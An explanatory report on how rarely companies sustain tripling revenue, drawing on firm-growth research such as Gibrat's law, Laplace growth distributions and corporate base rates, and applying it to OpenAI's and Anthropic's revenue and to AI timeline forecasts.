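# How often firms sustain tripling revenue, and what that says about AI timelines

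## What does tripling revenue mean, and why do AI forecasters watch it?

Revenue is the money a company earns from its customers before subtracting any costs. A company triples its revenue when its rate of sales at the end of a year is three times the rate at the start. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, seem to take in most of the revenue from the most capable AI models, and their combined revenue grew at least threefold a year from 2024 to mid-2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even doubles it in a year. Some scenarios of AI's future nonetheless assume that the tripling will continue year after year, and their large conclusions depend on that assumption.

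### Revenue, booked revenue and run rate

A hypothetical company sells $10 million of software in January, and its sales grow 9.6% each month, reaching $27.4 million in December. Its booked revenue for the year is the total for all twelve months, about $209 million. Booked revenue is the revenue a company has recognized in its accounts for a completed quarter or year.

In the first week of January, the founder tells a reporter that the company has a run rate of $329 million, which is December's sales multiplied by twelve. A run rate, or annualized revenue, is revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Here it exceeds the past year's actual sales by more than half, because December was the best month. The company would sell $329 million over the next year if sales stayed at the December level, and about $630 million if they kept rising by 9.6% a month.

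The run rate also depends on the period chosen. Multiplying the company's last quarter of revenue by four, instead of its last month by twelve, lowers the run rate to about $301 million. AI companies use short periods. OpenAI starts from its total revenue in a recent four-week period, according to Muppidi's *The Math Behind Anthropic’s Mad Revenue Growth*. Peers's *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* describes annualized revenue as, loosely, the last month times twelve, and complains that this isn't quite what investors need to know. A few unusual days can change such a figure a lot. Just after Cyber Monday, November 30, 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put ChatGPT's advertising business at a $3 billion run rate. It had been $2 billion before the holiday period, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes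 that nobody could yet tell whether the higher pace would last.

So two correct figures for one company can look contradictory. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic booked $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would total about $46 billion. Yet Anthropic reported a run rate above $65 billion for July, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

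Run rates also show a stall sooner than annual accounts do. If the invented company's sales stay flat after December, its run rate a year later will not have grown, but its accounts will show annual sales up from $209 million to $329 million, a rise of more than half.

OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently when they sell AI through other companies' cloud platforms. You and Bye explain that OpenAI books only the share that the cloud provider passes on, while Anthropic books everything the customer pays. The accounting rules depend on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic sees itself as the principal in each transaction, which lets it report the gross amount, and neither method is necessarily wrong. The difference makes Anthropic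 look larger relative to OpenAI than it would under a common standard, but it has much less effect on either company's growth rate. If the method inflates revenue by the same proportion at the start and end of a year, the growth rate stays the same. The method distorts growth only when the share of sales through cloud platforms changes.

### The arithmetic of tripling

The growth factor is revenue at the end of a period divided by revenue at its start. Tripling is a growth factor of 3, or 200% growth, because percentage growth counts only the increase. Some people mistakenly write "300% growth" for a tripling, when 300% growth means revenue quadrupled.

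Revenue that triples in a year at a steady rate grows 9.6% a month (the twelfth root of 3, minus one) or 31.6% a quarter (the fourth root of 3, minus one). The monthly rate is far below a twelfth of 200% because growth compounds. At this pace, revenue doubles about every seven and a half months. Five triplings in a row would turn $1 billion of revenue into $243 billion.

| Growth factor per year | Growth per month | Growth per quarter | Log growth rate | Growth factor over five years | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
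|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 10.7% | 0.41 | 7.6 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 18.9% | 0.69 | 32 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 31.6% | 1.10 | 243 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 12.2% | 41.4% | 1.39 | 1,024 | 5.0 |

The log growth rate in the table is the natural logarithm of the growth factor:

log growth rate = ln(revenue at the end ÷ revenue at the start)

Log growth rates are useful because they can be added across years. If a company's revenue quadruples in one year and grows by a factor of 2.25 in the next, it has grown ninefold, the same as if it had tripled twice. The yearly growth percentages, 300% and 125%, average 212.5%, which overstates the pace, since a tripling is 200% growth. The natural logarithms of the two growth factors, 1.39 and 0.81, add to 2.20 and average 1.10, the log growth rate of a tripling. Periods of different lengths are also easy to compare, because dividing the logarithm of total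 growth by the number of years gives a yearly rate.

Quarterly growth of 31.6% is therefore the threshold for staying on pace to triple revenue in a year. Nolan reports that Anthropic's booked revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, well above that threshold but down from 144% the quarter before. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

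### Timelines and takeoff

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters choose different levels, which accounts for some of their disagreements. Many use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Others choose something narrower. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the forecasting team behind the scenario AI 2027, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI.

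Takeoff is the period that follows, when AI goes from being able to do much human work to being far beyond human ability. Forecasters call it slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months to about a year.

The date and the speed are separate questions. AI might match human researchers in 2029 but take fifteen years to pull far ahead of them because chips or electricity were scarce, or it might not match them until 2050 and then pull far ahead in six months. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, forecast the date and the speed separately. Lifland's middle estimate for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085. For the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, Lifland gave a 30%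 chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than three.

OpenAI drew the same distinction in its February 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion, reproduces the passage, which pairs early or late dates with slow or fast takeoffs. Many at OpenAI thought an early date with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff to leave more time to solve the safety problem. OpenAI's statement adds that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

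People who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore still disagree widely about what follows. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that even relative skeptics of AI risk now often expect AGI within ten years or think it has already arrived. According to the essay, they are not alarmed because many of them expect a very long wait between AGI and any transformation of the real world.

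### Why forecasters watch revenue

Forecasters watch revenue because it shows what customers will pay for AI, which test scores don't measure. You and Bye put that at almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models in August 2026. They also describe a loop through which revenue causes progress: better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that estimated revenue for the AI 2027 scenario, projected that sales on the scenario's scale would pay for the computing infrastructure it requires before AI can speed up its own development.

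Extrapolating revenue gives a crude AI timeline. The AI Futures model's write-up describes this method, though the model itself uses a more detailed one. The leading developers' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was growing 4.1-fold a year. To reach $100 trillion, which is most of the world's yearly output, it would have to grow 5,000-fold. Dividing the natural logarithm of 5,000 (8.52) by that of 4.1 (1.41) gives six years, or the end of 2031. The date depends heavily on the growth rate. If revenue tripled each year, the date would be 2033, and if it doubled, 2038.

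The forecasters concede that this method is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology sector that grew fast eventually leveled off. They still give it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, and so might not run out of customers as earlier products did. They also note that nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI. In a similar calculation from a later starting point, You and Bye find that continued tripling would make AI revenue as large as the world economy in about six years. They call the calculation very naive, and use it only to make the point that within those six years, either growth slows or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

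### The argument

Put in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The leading AI developers have multiplied their revenue several-fold a year.
2. Some AI scenarios assume that they will continue to do so.
3. Very few firms have ever grown that fast for long, and hardly any of them were already large.
4. Therefore either the developers' growth will slow, or AI is unlike earlier products.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $13 billion in August 2025, which means it grew by a factor of 3.2 a year. You and Bye found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. This record is short, though, and starts from a small base.

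In FutureSearch's published projection, key segments of the business keep growing by more than 200% a year. FutureSearch makes this forecast conditional on AI's abilities improving at recent rates.

How rare such growth is depends on which firms are counted. In one count, reported by the news site The Decoder, Epoch AI found seven US companies in the past fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales in ten years or less. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, growing about 39% a year on average. A company that tripled its sales every year would take just over two years. OpenAI's reported projection at the time, from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, would have easily broken the record, and it required revenue only to double each year or grow slightly less.

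Revenue cannot keep tripling for long in an economy that stays roughly its current size, so either revenue growth will slow or the economy will grow much larger. We don't know which will happen, or when. The record of other firms helps answer that only to the extent that carmakers and social networks are a fair comparison for AI. FutureSearch argues that they are not, because AI agents could compete for the trillions of dollars that the world spends on knowledge work. A slowdown would not necessarily mean that AI had disappointed, since revenue that doubled each year would still grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

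According to You and Bye, the disagreement is about what drives the growth. Some of it comes from diffusion, as more people start using what existing models can already do, and diffusion usually slows after a few years. The rest comes from improvements in the models. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT appeared, then threefold in 2024. You and Bye think the 2026 surge, which came after coding agents became much more capable, could fade in the same way. But if each new ability brings in new customers, growth can stay fast for as long as the models keep improving.

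## How rare is it for a firm to triple its revenue in one year?

Most firms' sales change little from one year to the next. In *Nonlinear Firm Dynamics*, Melcangi and Sarpietro (2024) studied publicly traded US manufacturers from 1987 to 2017 and found that about two thirds of yearly changes in sales were smaller than 20% in either direction, after removing differences between industries and the general trend. A tripling is far outside that range. Economists who study firm growth mostly publish the shape of the distribution of growth rates rather than a count of triplings, so estimating the chance of a tripling requires fitting a curve to that distribution. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve and the size of the firm.

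### Gibrat's law

The usual starting point is a model that the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behavior in economics*, set out its assumptions: a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, its growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in any other, and firms do not affect one another. Economists call the first assumption Gibrat's law, or the law of proportionate effect. The model is

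size next year = size this year × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random shock from the same distribution for every firm.

If the model were right, a firm with $10 billion of sales would be as likely to triple them as a firm with $1 million. *Framing the empirical findings on firm growth* points out that no firm would persistently outgrow the rest either. A run of fast years would be luck. In the model, growth is the product of many small shocks, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Such sums tend toward a normal distribution, under which extreme years almost never happen.

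Gibrat was roughly right about average growth, since Amaral and colleagues found no significant relation between a firm's size and its mean growth rate. But his model implies that the gaps between large and small firms widen without limit, and they found that the distribution of firm sizes barely changed over twenty years. More important here, the model is wrong about the shape of the growth distribution and how its width varies with firm size, which together determine how often firms triple their revenue.

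### The tent-shaped distribution

In *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (*Nature*, 1996), Stanley, Amaral and colleagues used data on all publicly traded US manufacturers between 1975 and 1991. They found that annual log growth rates among firms with similar sales follow a Laplace distribution. Growth rates cluster tightly around the average, and their frequency falls by a constant proportion with each equal step away from it. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this distribution looks like a tent, with straight sides and a sharp peak. A normal curve on the same chart is a parabola, whose sides get steeper further from the average.

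If m is the mean log growth rate and b is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) divided by √2, the Laplace density is

density at r = (1 ÷ 2b) × exp(−|r − m| ÷ b)

Adding up the density beyond some point x above the mean gives the chance of growth faster than x:

P(log growth above x) = ½ exp(−(x − m)/b)

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's log growth rate has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Then b is 0.25 ÷ √2, or 0.177. A tripling is a log growth rate of 1.099, which is 1.049 above the mean, or 5.93 times b. Half of exp(−5.93) is 0.0013, so the firm has about a 1 in 750 chance of at least tripling its revenue in a year. It has about a 1 in 76 chance of at least doubling it.

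Under a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, a tripling is 4.19 standard deviations above the mean and has about a 1 in 73,000 chance of happening. Changing only the curve changes the estimated chance almost a hundredfold.

### Why the curve is a tent

A sample that mixes steady industries with volatile ones could have fat tails, meaning more extreme years than a normal curve predicts, even if no single industry did. Bottazzi and Secchi tested for this in *Explaining the Distribution of Firms Growth Rates*, using data on 8,091 Italian manufacturers in 55 sectors from 1989 to 1996. They fitted each sector with a family of curves whose shape parameter is 1 for a Laplace curve and 2 for a normal one. The parameter was 0.965 for all sectors together, and it was significantly outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1 in only four sectors. The Laplace shape, which has fatter tails than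 a normal curve, therefore appears within sectors too.

Their explanation is that business opportunities attract further opportunities. The process is like drawing balls at random from an urn that starts with one for each firm. The firm whose ball is drawn gets an opportunity, and the ball goes back with another for the same firm, which makes that firm more likely to be drawn next time. After many draws, most firms have few opportunities and a handful have very many. Each opportunity raises or lowers a firm's sales by a small random amount, so sales can change a lot in a single year at firms with many opportunities.

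With 100 firms and 100 opportunities, the distribution of growth rates looks fairly normal near the middle but has fatter tails. With 10,000 opportunities, it is almost identical to a Laplace distribution. If every firm were equally likely to get each opportunity, the distribution would stay normal however many opportunities there were.

In this model, a firm can have an extreme year just because many ordinary events happen to it. That loosely resembles the feedback loop between revenue and better AI models that Epoch AI's analysts describe. But in the urn model, an opportunity attracts others whether it turns out well or badly, and a firm with a great many opportunities is as likely to shrink dramatically as to grow.

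### Large firms and small firms

Stanley and colleagues also found that the spread of growth rates narrows as firms get larger. The relation is a power law over seven orders of magnitude of sales:

standard deviation is proportional to sales^(−β)

Amaral and colleagues put the exponent β at 0.20, give or take 0.03. Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues (2018), in *Growth volatility and size*, found almost the same value, 0.18, in official business registers from many countries. With β at 0.20, a firm needs 32 times the sales to have half the spread in growth rates. If a large firm were a bundle of equal, independent businesses, β would be 0.5 and four times the sales would be enough. So large firms are steadier than small ones, but much less steady than that diversification would make them.

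Small differences in spread greatly change the chance of a tripling. The table keeps the mean at 0.05 and applies the exponent of 0.20 to the earlier example.

| Sales compared with the example firm | Standard deviation | Chance of tripling, Laplace curve | Chance of tripling, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thirty-second | 0.50 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 56 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 73,000 |
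| 32 times | 0.125 | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 41 quadrillion |

The small firm is about nineteen times as likely as the example firm to triple its revenue in one year. The choice of curve makes little difference for the small firm, because a tripling is only about two standard deviations above its mean.

The bottom row assumes that the power law holds for the largest firms, but recent evidence casts doubt on this. Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025), in *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, examined about 1.7 million yearly records of French manufacturers from 2000 to 2019. They found that the spread of growth rates fell steeply with size up to roughly €350,000 of sales, with an exponent of about 0.5, and was almost flat above that, with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.08. They chose the dividing line for illustration and warn against reading the estimates too exactly. Moran, Secchi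 and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, found a milder version of the same pattern among listed US companies, where growth at the very largest firms varied more than the power law predicts.

The difference matters a great deal for large companies. If one firm has a standard deviation of 0.50 and another has a thousand times its sales, the larger firm's chance of tripling is about 1 in 270,000 with an exponent of 0.20, but between 1 in 130 and 1 in 350 with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.08. The French exponents are not a safe guide to tech giants, because they come from manufacturers that are mostly far smaller. Epoch AI's finding that large technology companies very rarely even double their revenue deserves more weight, because it is based on such companies.

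### The far tails

Even the Laplace curve underestimates how often extreme years occur. Amaral and colleagues noticed that the tails in their data were somewhat fatter than the curve predicts. In a larger sample of listed US companies, Moran and colleagues found that about 1 in 1,000 yearly changes were increases or decreases in sales by a factor of more than 150. A Laplace curve with a standard deviation of 0.50 would predict about 1 in 1.4 million. Presumably many of the firms with such large changes had hardly any sales at the start or end of the year.

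Moran and colleagues then measured each firm's growth against its own average and usual variability. About 90% of the results fell in a range where a normal curve fits well. Outside that range, the frequency of extreme years fell more slowly than in a Laplace distribution, for both large and small firms. So even a firm with a long record of steady growth can have a year far outside its usual range.

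Researchers disagree about which firms' growth rates have the fattest tails. *The Growth of Business Firms* traces the fat tails mainly to small companies with one or a few products, whose sales can jump when a new product succeeds. Santos (2022), in *The distribution of firm growth, and business cycles*, finds in Portuguese census data that the tails get heavier relative to the spread as firms get larger, and attributes this to dependence on a few big customers. On either account, a very large firm with few products or few major customers might keep some of the volatility of a small one.

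Melcangi and Sarpietro found that firm growth rates have heavier tails than a normal or Laplace curve. They divided the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of growth rates by the width of the range that holds the middle half. This ratio is 2.9 for a normal curve and 4.3 for a Laplace curve. In their data it was 7.2, and it was above 5 even among the largest firms.

A Laplace curve fitted to their data puts the chance of a tripling at about 1 in 840 if it matches the share of changes smaller than 20% (two thirds), or about 1 in 47 if it matches the overall standard deviation of 0.49. The second estimate fits better with the ratio of 7.2, which implies that the fastest-growing 2.5% of cases had growth factors of roughly 2.5 or more. So a tripling may happen in about one case in fifty among listed manufacturers of all sizes. The figure of 1 in 750 describes a steadier firm than the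 average one in that sample.

### Gaps in the data

Most US studies use Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies, so they leave out private firms. *The Empirical Distribution of Firm Dynamics and Its Macro Implications* (Berlingieri, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million Spanish firms, private and public, from 2005 to 2014. The standard deviation of their revenue growth was 0.65. The kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was 29, compared with 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Patterns were similar in Italy, Portugal, France and Norway. Samples of listed firms probably make triplings look rarer than they are among firms in general.

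Mergers have the opposite effect. A company that buys another with twice its sales triples its revenue, even if neither company sells anything more. Bottazzi and Secchi adjusted for this by treating firms that merged at any point as one firm throughout. This affected fewer than 15% of the firms in their sample.

Inflation also adds to sales growth, so Amaral and colleagues converted all sales to 1987 dollars. In the worked example, 10% inflation would raise the chance that a firm's sales triple in current dollars by about 70%, while 3% inflation would raise it by less than 20%.

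Growth statistics also exclude firms that go bankrupt or are absorbed by another company during the year, because a growth rate requires sales figures for both years. If a tenth of firms disappeared this way and none of them had tripled their revenue, a chance of 1 in 750 among the survivors would be about 1 in 830 among all the firms that started the year. The effect is small over one year but builds up over several.

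Minimum size cutoffs cause a similar problem. A small firm that shrinks below the cutoff drops out of the sample, which hides part of the variation in growth among small firms. Capasso and Cefis (2012) showed that such cutoffs bias estimates of how the spread of growth rates changes with firm size. Even after they corrected for this bias in Dutch data, growth rates varied less among larger firms.

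### From one year to three

Scenarios of continued tripling need several such years in a row. It is tempting to multiply the one-year chances, which for the example firm gives (1/750)³, or about 1 in 420 million. That is correct only if the years are independent and the chance stays the same. The general rule is

P(three triplings) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

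Suppose a firm has a 1 in 750 chance of tripling its revenue in a year, but a firm that has just tripled its revenue has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so again the next year. The chance of tripling three years in a row is then 1 in 75,000, more than 5,000 times higher than if the years were independent.

Multiplying one-year probabilities can give the wrong answer even when each firm's growth is independent from year to year. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 0.25 for 90% of firms and 0.50 for the other 10%. About 1 firm in 265 triples in any one year, and cubing that probability gives 1 in 19 million. But the actual chance that a randomly chosen firm triples three years in a row is about 1 in 585,000, because nearly all the firms that do so are in the more volatile 10%.

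However, tripling becomes less likely as a firm grows. If the exponent of 0.20 holds, each tripling narrows the spread of a firm's growth rates by about a fifth, and the example firm's chance of tripling three years in a row falls to about 1 in 49 billion.

The evidence is mixed on whether a firm's growth in one year is independent of its growth in other years. When Bottazzi and Secchi measured growth over seven years instead of one, the distribution of growth rates moved partway from a Laplace curve toward a normal one, as it would if the years were independent. But this shift slowed as the period lengthened, and they doubted that an advantage built up in one year would disappear at the start of the next. Earlier studies that Amaral and colleagues reviewed also disagree. One found that fast years tend to follow fast years, another found no link, and others suggested that growth falls back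 toward the average.

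## How long does very fast growth last?

Very fast growth usually fades within a year or two. Companies that have been growing quickly tend to keep outgrowing the average company, but the most extreme growth rates almost never last. Studies can seem to disagree because they define fast growth differently.

### Runs of above-median growth

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, tested whether US listed companies have runs of high growth more often than they would by chance. A company had a run if it grew faster than that year's median company several years in a row. They used accounts from 1951 to 1998, covering about 2,900 companies in an average year. If each year were a separate coin toss, half of all companies would beat the median in one year and about 3% would beat it five years in a row.

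| Years in a row above the median | Companies that managed it in sales | Companies that managed it in profit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Five-year runs of sales growth were twice as common as chance would produce, and ten-year runs were about nine times as common. A company whose growth had beaten the median five years in a row had a 63% chance of beating it again the next year, compared with 33% for a company that had been below the median for five years.

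The long runs could come from momentum, where success one year helps bring success the next, or from lasting differences between companies. Counting runs can't separate the two. Chan and colleagues suggest that sales growth might persist because shifts in customer demand tend to last, and because a company can keep opening stores, entering new markets or improving its products. Managers can also raise sales with discounts and easy credit. That would help explain why profit growth, unlike sales growth, persisted no more than chance would predict.

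Beating the median is a low standard, though. The median company's sales grew about 11% in a year, which would make them only 1.7 times as large after five years at that rate. In the same study, a company had to grow about 122% to be among the fastest-growing 2% in a single year, but only 40.5% a year to be among them over five years and 27.6% a year over ten. Sales at the five-year threshold rose 5.5-fold, whereas five years of 122% growth would have raised them 54-fold. Among large companies, the threshold was 48% for one year and 22% a year over ten.

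These figures measure sales per share, with dividends reinvested, because the study was written for investors. A company that doubled both its sales and its number of shares would show no growth. The method therefore understates growth at companies that pay for expansion by issuing new shares, as AI developers do.

The figures also leave out companies that disappeared before the end of the period, which tended to grow more slowly. Chan and colleagues found that 6.6% of companies that lasted ten years had a five-year run of sales growth, against 4.5% of those that lasted at least five years but dropped out before the tenth. Leaving out the companies that disappeared therefore makes growth look more durable than it is, but it doesn't account for all the persistence.

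Technology companies did somewhat better, with 8.5% beating the median for five years. Part of that advantage comes from comparing them with the whole market, including slow-growing utilities. The hedge fund Verdad Capital has since repeated the test on data from 1997 to 2021, according to Stockopedia's *Where is the best place to look for multi-baggers?* The fund again found some persistence over long periods, though hardly any after a single year.

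### One-hit wonders

Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2012) set a much higher standard in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, counting only the fastest growers as high-growth firms. They used 432,689 observations of Swedish firms from 1997 to 2008. High-growth firms were very unlikely to repeat that growth, and their growth had been declining in the three years before the fast period. They concluded that such firms are essentially "one-hit wonders" and doubted that governments could do much good by singling them out for support.

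*The dynamics of high-growth firms*, a report by the Swedish government agency Tillväxtanalys, reached a slightly milder conclusion. It covered all private firms from 1999 to 2008, measured growth by number of employees, and compared each firm's growth over three years with its growth over the previous three. Faster growth in one period generally went with slower growth in the next, most strongly among high-growth firms. Yet those firms were still more likely than most to keep growing. Both can be true because most firms hardly grow at all, so a firm that doubles its staff and then adds another 10% has slowed sharply but is still growing faster than most.

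The American and Swedish results are compatible because firms that grow faster than average tend to keep doing so, but the very fastest growers usually don't stay among the fastest for long. The samples also differ in firm size. A Swedish firm with three employees can double by hiring three more, and may never need to do so again, whereas listed American companies are mostly much larger. OpenAI and Anthropic are similar in size to the American companies but grow more like the Swedish high-growth firms, so neither study is a close match.

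### How often companies of each size kept growing

Credit Suisse's *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) takes company size into account directly. It uses inflation-adjusted sales from 1950 to 2015 for the world's thousand most valuable listed companies, grouped by their starting sales. For each group, it gives the number of companies that grew at each rate over one, three, five and ten years. The fastest category is growth above 45% a year.

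| Starting sales (2015 dollars) | Above 45% for 1 year | Above 45% a year for 3 years | For 5 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $3 billion to $4.5 billion | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

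Fast growth becomes much rarer as companies get larger and as the period gets longer. Growth averaged more than 45% a year in 133 of the dataset's 41,645 ten-year records, and 122 of those 133 began with sales under $325 million. None of the 2,152 three-year records for companies with more than $50 billion of sales reached 45% annual growth.

Even the top category is far below the growth that some AI scenarios assume. Growth of 45% a year triples sales in three years, while tripling every year multiplies them by 27. The rates are averages over the whole period, so a company that tripled its sales in one year and then grew by just under 1% a year would still be in the 45% category after three years. The table therefore counts many companies whose fast growth lasted only a year.

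Counting mergers and leaving out companies that disappeared also make fast growth look more common than it is. A company with under $325 million of sales often ranks among the world's thousand most valuable only because investors already expect it to grow, so the top row probably overstates the chances of fast growth for small companies in general.

The authors tried their method on Tesla. In February 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to grow sales by 50% a year for ten years, starting from about $6 billion. No company with starting sales between $4.5 billion and $7 billion had ever averaged more than 35% over ten years, and only about 1 in 500 had averaged between 30% and 35%.

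Base rates can change, however. In 2016, Mauboussin and colleagues found no company with at least $100 billion of sales that had kept growing at a mid-teens rate for as long as one analyst expected Amazon to. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) reports that Amazon's sales were $136 billion in 2016, and that analysts' estimates as of June 2021 implied growth of 27.6% a year from 2016 to 2022.

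They attributed part of the change to the growing importance of intangible assets such as software, which a company can copy and share cheaply. That lets successful companies grow faster, but a better product can quickly make an old one worthless. In their data on US listed companies from 1984 to 2020, the median technology company grew 7.9% a year over five years, compared with 5.0% for manufacturers, and growth rates varied more among technology companies. But growth still depended heavily on size. Technology companies with sales of $10 billion to $25 billion averaged 5.0% a year over five years, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points.

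### The base rates applied to OpenAI

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, an average of 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, compared this with 18,897 five-year records from 1950 to 2024 of US listed companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion of sales in 2024 dollars. These companies grew by an average of 7.0% a year, and none grew as fast as OpenAI projected.

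They then used OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of about $13 billion and its forecast of $200 billion for 2030, which would require growth of 72.7% a year. They found no match for that growth in nearly 3,700 records of companies starting with $10 billion to $15 billion of sales, or in more than 16,400 records when they widened the group to companies with at least $6.5 billion.

Growth that no company in the record has achieved may still be possible. Mauboussin and Callahan mention a common rule that if an event has never happened in N trials, 3 ÷ N is a reasonable upper limit for its probability. For the 108% forecast, that gives about 1 in 6,300. But the rule assumes independent trials, and the 18,897 records came from only 2,229 companies. One company's growth from 2001 to 2006 overlaps heavily with its growth from 2002 to 2007. Counting each company once raises the limit to about 1 in 740.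 Even that limit may be too low for an unusual company like OpenAI, because the calculation treats it as a random draw from all listed companies of its size.

Mauboussin and Callahan start from the base rate and raise OpenAI's odds for two reasons. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok, though many of its users don't pay. And OpenAI's revenue grew about 250% in 2025, well ahead of the average pace it needed. They also note that OpenAI was spending far more cash than it took in and would almost certainly need large sums from outside investors to keep growing so fast.

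OpenAI has since grown much faster than 72.7% a year. Steady growth at that rate would bring in about $22 billion in 2026, but its run rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of September. This is one year of a five-year forecast, but the base rate alone would clearly have been a poor guide to it.

### Software investors and growth retention

Software investors have their own benchmark because they back small companies that are supposed to grow very fast. The venture investor Neeraj Agrawal proposed "triple, triple, double, double, double" as a route to the stock market. On this path, a company starting with $2 million of annual recurring revenue (yearly income from subscriptions) would reach $144 million in five years. Tunguz, another software investor, describes the path as three triplings followed by two doublings, which would lead to $216 million.

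In both versions, tripling stops after two or three years, while the company is still small. The percentage growth rate falls from 200% in the first year to 100% in the fifth. Investors describe this kind of slowdown with a single number, growth retention, which they also call growth endurance or growth persistence:

r = this year's percentage growth ÷ last year's percentage growth

If a company grows 200% one year and 140% the next, its growth retention is 0.7. Assuming that r stays the same every year, and writing g for the latest annual growth rate, future revenue is

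revenue after T years = starting revenue × the product, for k = 1 to T, of (1 + g·r^k)

Suppose a small company has just tripled its revenue to $10 million, so g is 2, or 200%. With r at 0.7, growth the next year is 2 × 0.7, or 140%, and revenue reaches $24 million. The year after, growth is 2 × 0.7², or 98%. The table also shows r at 0.84, the average yearly retention if growth falls from 200% to 100% in four steps, as on the investors' path.

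| Years from now | Growth, r = 0.7 | Revenue, r = 0.7 | Growth, r = 0.84 | Revenue, r = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | $10 million | 200% | $10 million |
| 1 | 140% | $24 million | 168% | $27 million |
| 2 | 98% | $48 million | 141% | $65 million |
| 3 | 69% | $80 million | 119% | $141 million |
| 4 | 48% | $119 million | 100% | $282 million |
| 5 | 34% | $158 million | 84% | $518 million |

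Five more triplings would have produced $2.43 billion. With any r below 1, the company never triples its revenue again. At 0.7, it has only one more year of hypergrowth (growth above 100%). Revenue after five years is also very sensitive to r, and is more than three times as high at 0.84 as at 0.7.

The retention of about 0.7 that software investors often use as a rule of thumb is a poor substitute for a measurement on a representative sample. Investors know most about the companies they funded and the ones that went public, and survivors are overrepresented in both groups. Suppose ten companies each triple their revenue. The next year, five of them grow 140% and go public, while the other five grow 20% and stay private. An investor who looks only at the public companies would estimate retention at 0.7. Average growth across all ten is 80%, which is a retention of 0.4. The triple-and-double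 path has the same weakness, since it describes companies on their way to a stock market listing.

The record of large listed companies suggests a much faster fade. Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.30 between a company's sales growth in one year and the next, where 1 would mean that growth rates kept their relative positions perfectly and 0 would mean no relation. They turn such a correlation into a forecast like this:

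expected growth = average growth + correlation × (latest growth − average growth)

If the median one-year growth of 5.8% is used as the average, a company that had just grown 200% would grow about 64% the next year and 23% the year after, a first-year retention of about 0.32. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a company that has just tripled. The researchers capped the most extreme 2% of growth rates at each end before calculating the correlation, so it comes almost entirely from companies with ordinary growth.

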